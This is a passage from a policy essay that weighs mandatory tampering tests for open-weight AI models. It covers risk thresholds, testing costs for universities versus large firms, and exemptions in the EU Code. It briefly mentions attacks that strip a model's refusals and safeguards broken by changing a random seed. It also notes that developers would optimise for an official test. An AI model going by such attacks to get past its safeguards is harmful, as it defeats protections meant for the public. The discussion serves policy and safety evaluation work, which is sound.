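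Scientists can estimate the measurement error and the link between scores and harm, but how much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a political question that a government or another publicly accountable body should answer. If each country set its own limit, one with strong defences might reasonably choose a high limit, but once a developer there published the weights, people in every other country could download them. Tse and colleagues report that a United Nations scientific panel has called shared thresholds urgent. Countries would probably find it easier to agree on a common test first and argue about the threshold afterwards.

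### Should tests be mandatory?

The first argument for compulsory testing is that regulators can't recall released model weights as they can a dangerous car. Voluntary practice has also left large gaps. Besides the missing tampering tests, Meta published its most advanced open-weight models of 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out. Casper and colleagues observe that private developers currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards. A developer who pays for months of testing may also lose users to one who skips it, and a rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage.

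Opponents can argue that the cost would fall unevenly. Suppose a full set of tests with outside specialists costs $300,000. That is 0.3% of the budget for a company that spent $100 million training its model, and 60% for a university group that spent $500,000. The university might stop publishing weights, or offer its model only through an API, where nobody could inspect it. A rule meant to make open models safer would then leave more of the field to large companies with closed models, and reduce the outside research that exposed weak safeguards.

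Limiting the rule to powerful models answers much of this objection. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open-weight models near the frontier in fields relevant to serious harm, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. The EU has a similar limit in its systemic-risk category, and the Code lets small and medium-sized firms give less detail in their reports. Cheaper screening could identify which models need the full tests. If a small model does badly on dangerous tasks even after a basic attack removes its refusals, there is little reason to make its developer pay for a month of expert work.

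Such a rule adds the cost of a tampering test for open-weight developers, but publishing the weights also relieves them of some duties, so the complaint that the rule favours closed models is only partly right. Under the Code, signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and models less capable than an existing open one are exempt. Companies that keep their models closed go on paying for security, monitoring and filters. A fair comparison would count the whole cost of each kind of release.

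A more serious objection is that the tests aren't good enough to be written into law. A law requiring safeguards to withstand the attacks of 2024 would have certified some that later testers broke by changing a random seed. Developers would have optimised for the official test, and buyers would have trusted the certificate. This is a strong argument against legislating a fixed list of attacks and a pass mark today, but a much weaker one against requiring developers of the most capable models to commission independent tampering tests and disclose the results. If a weak test's methods and failures are public, other researchers can at least correct it.
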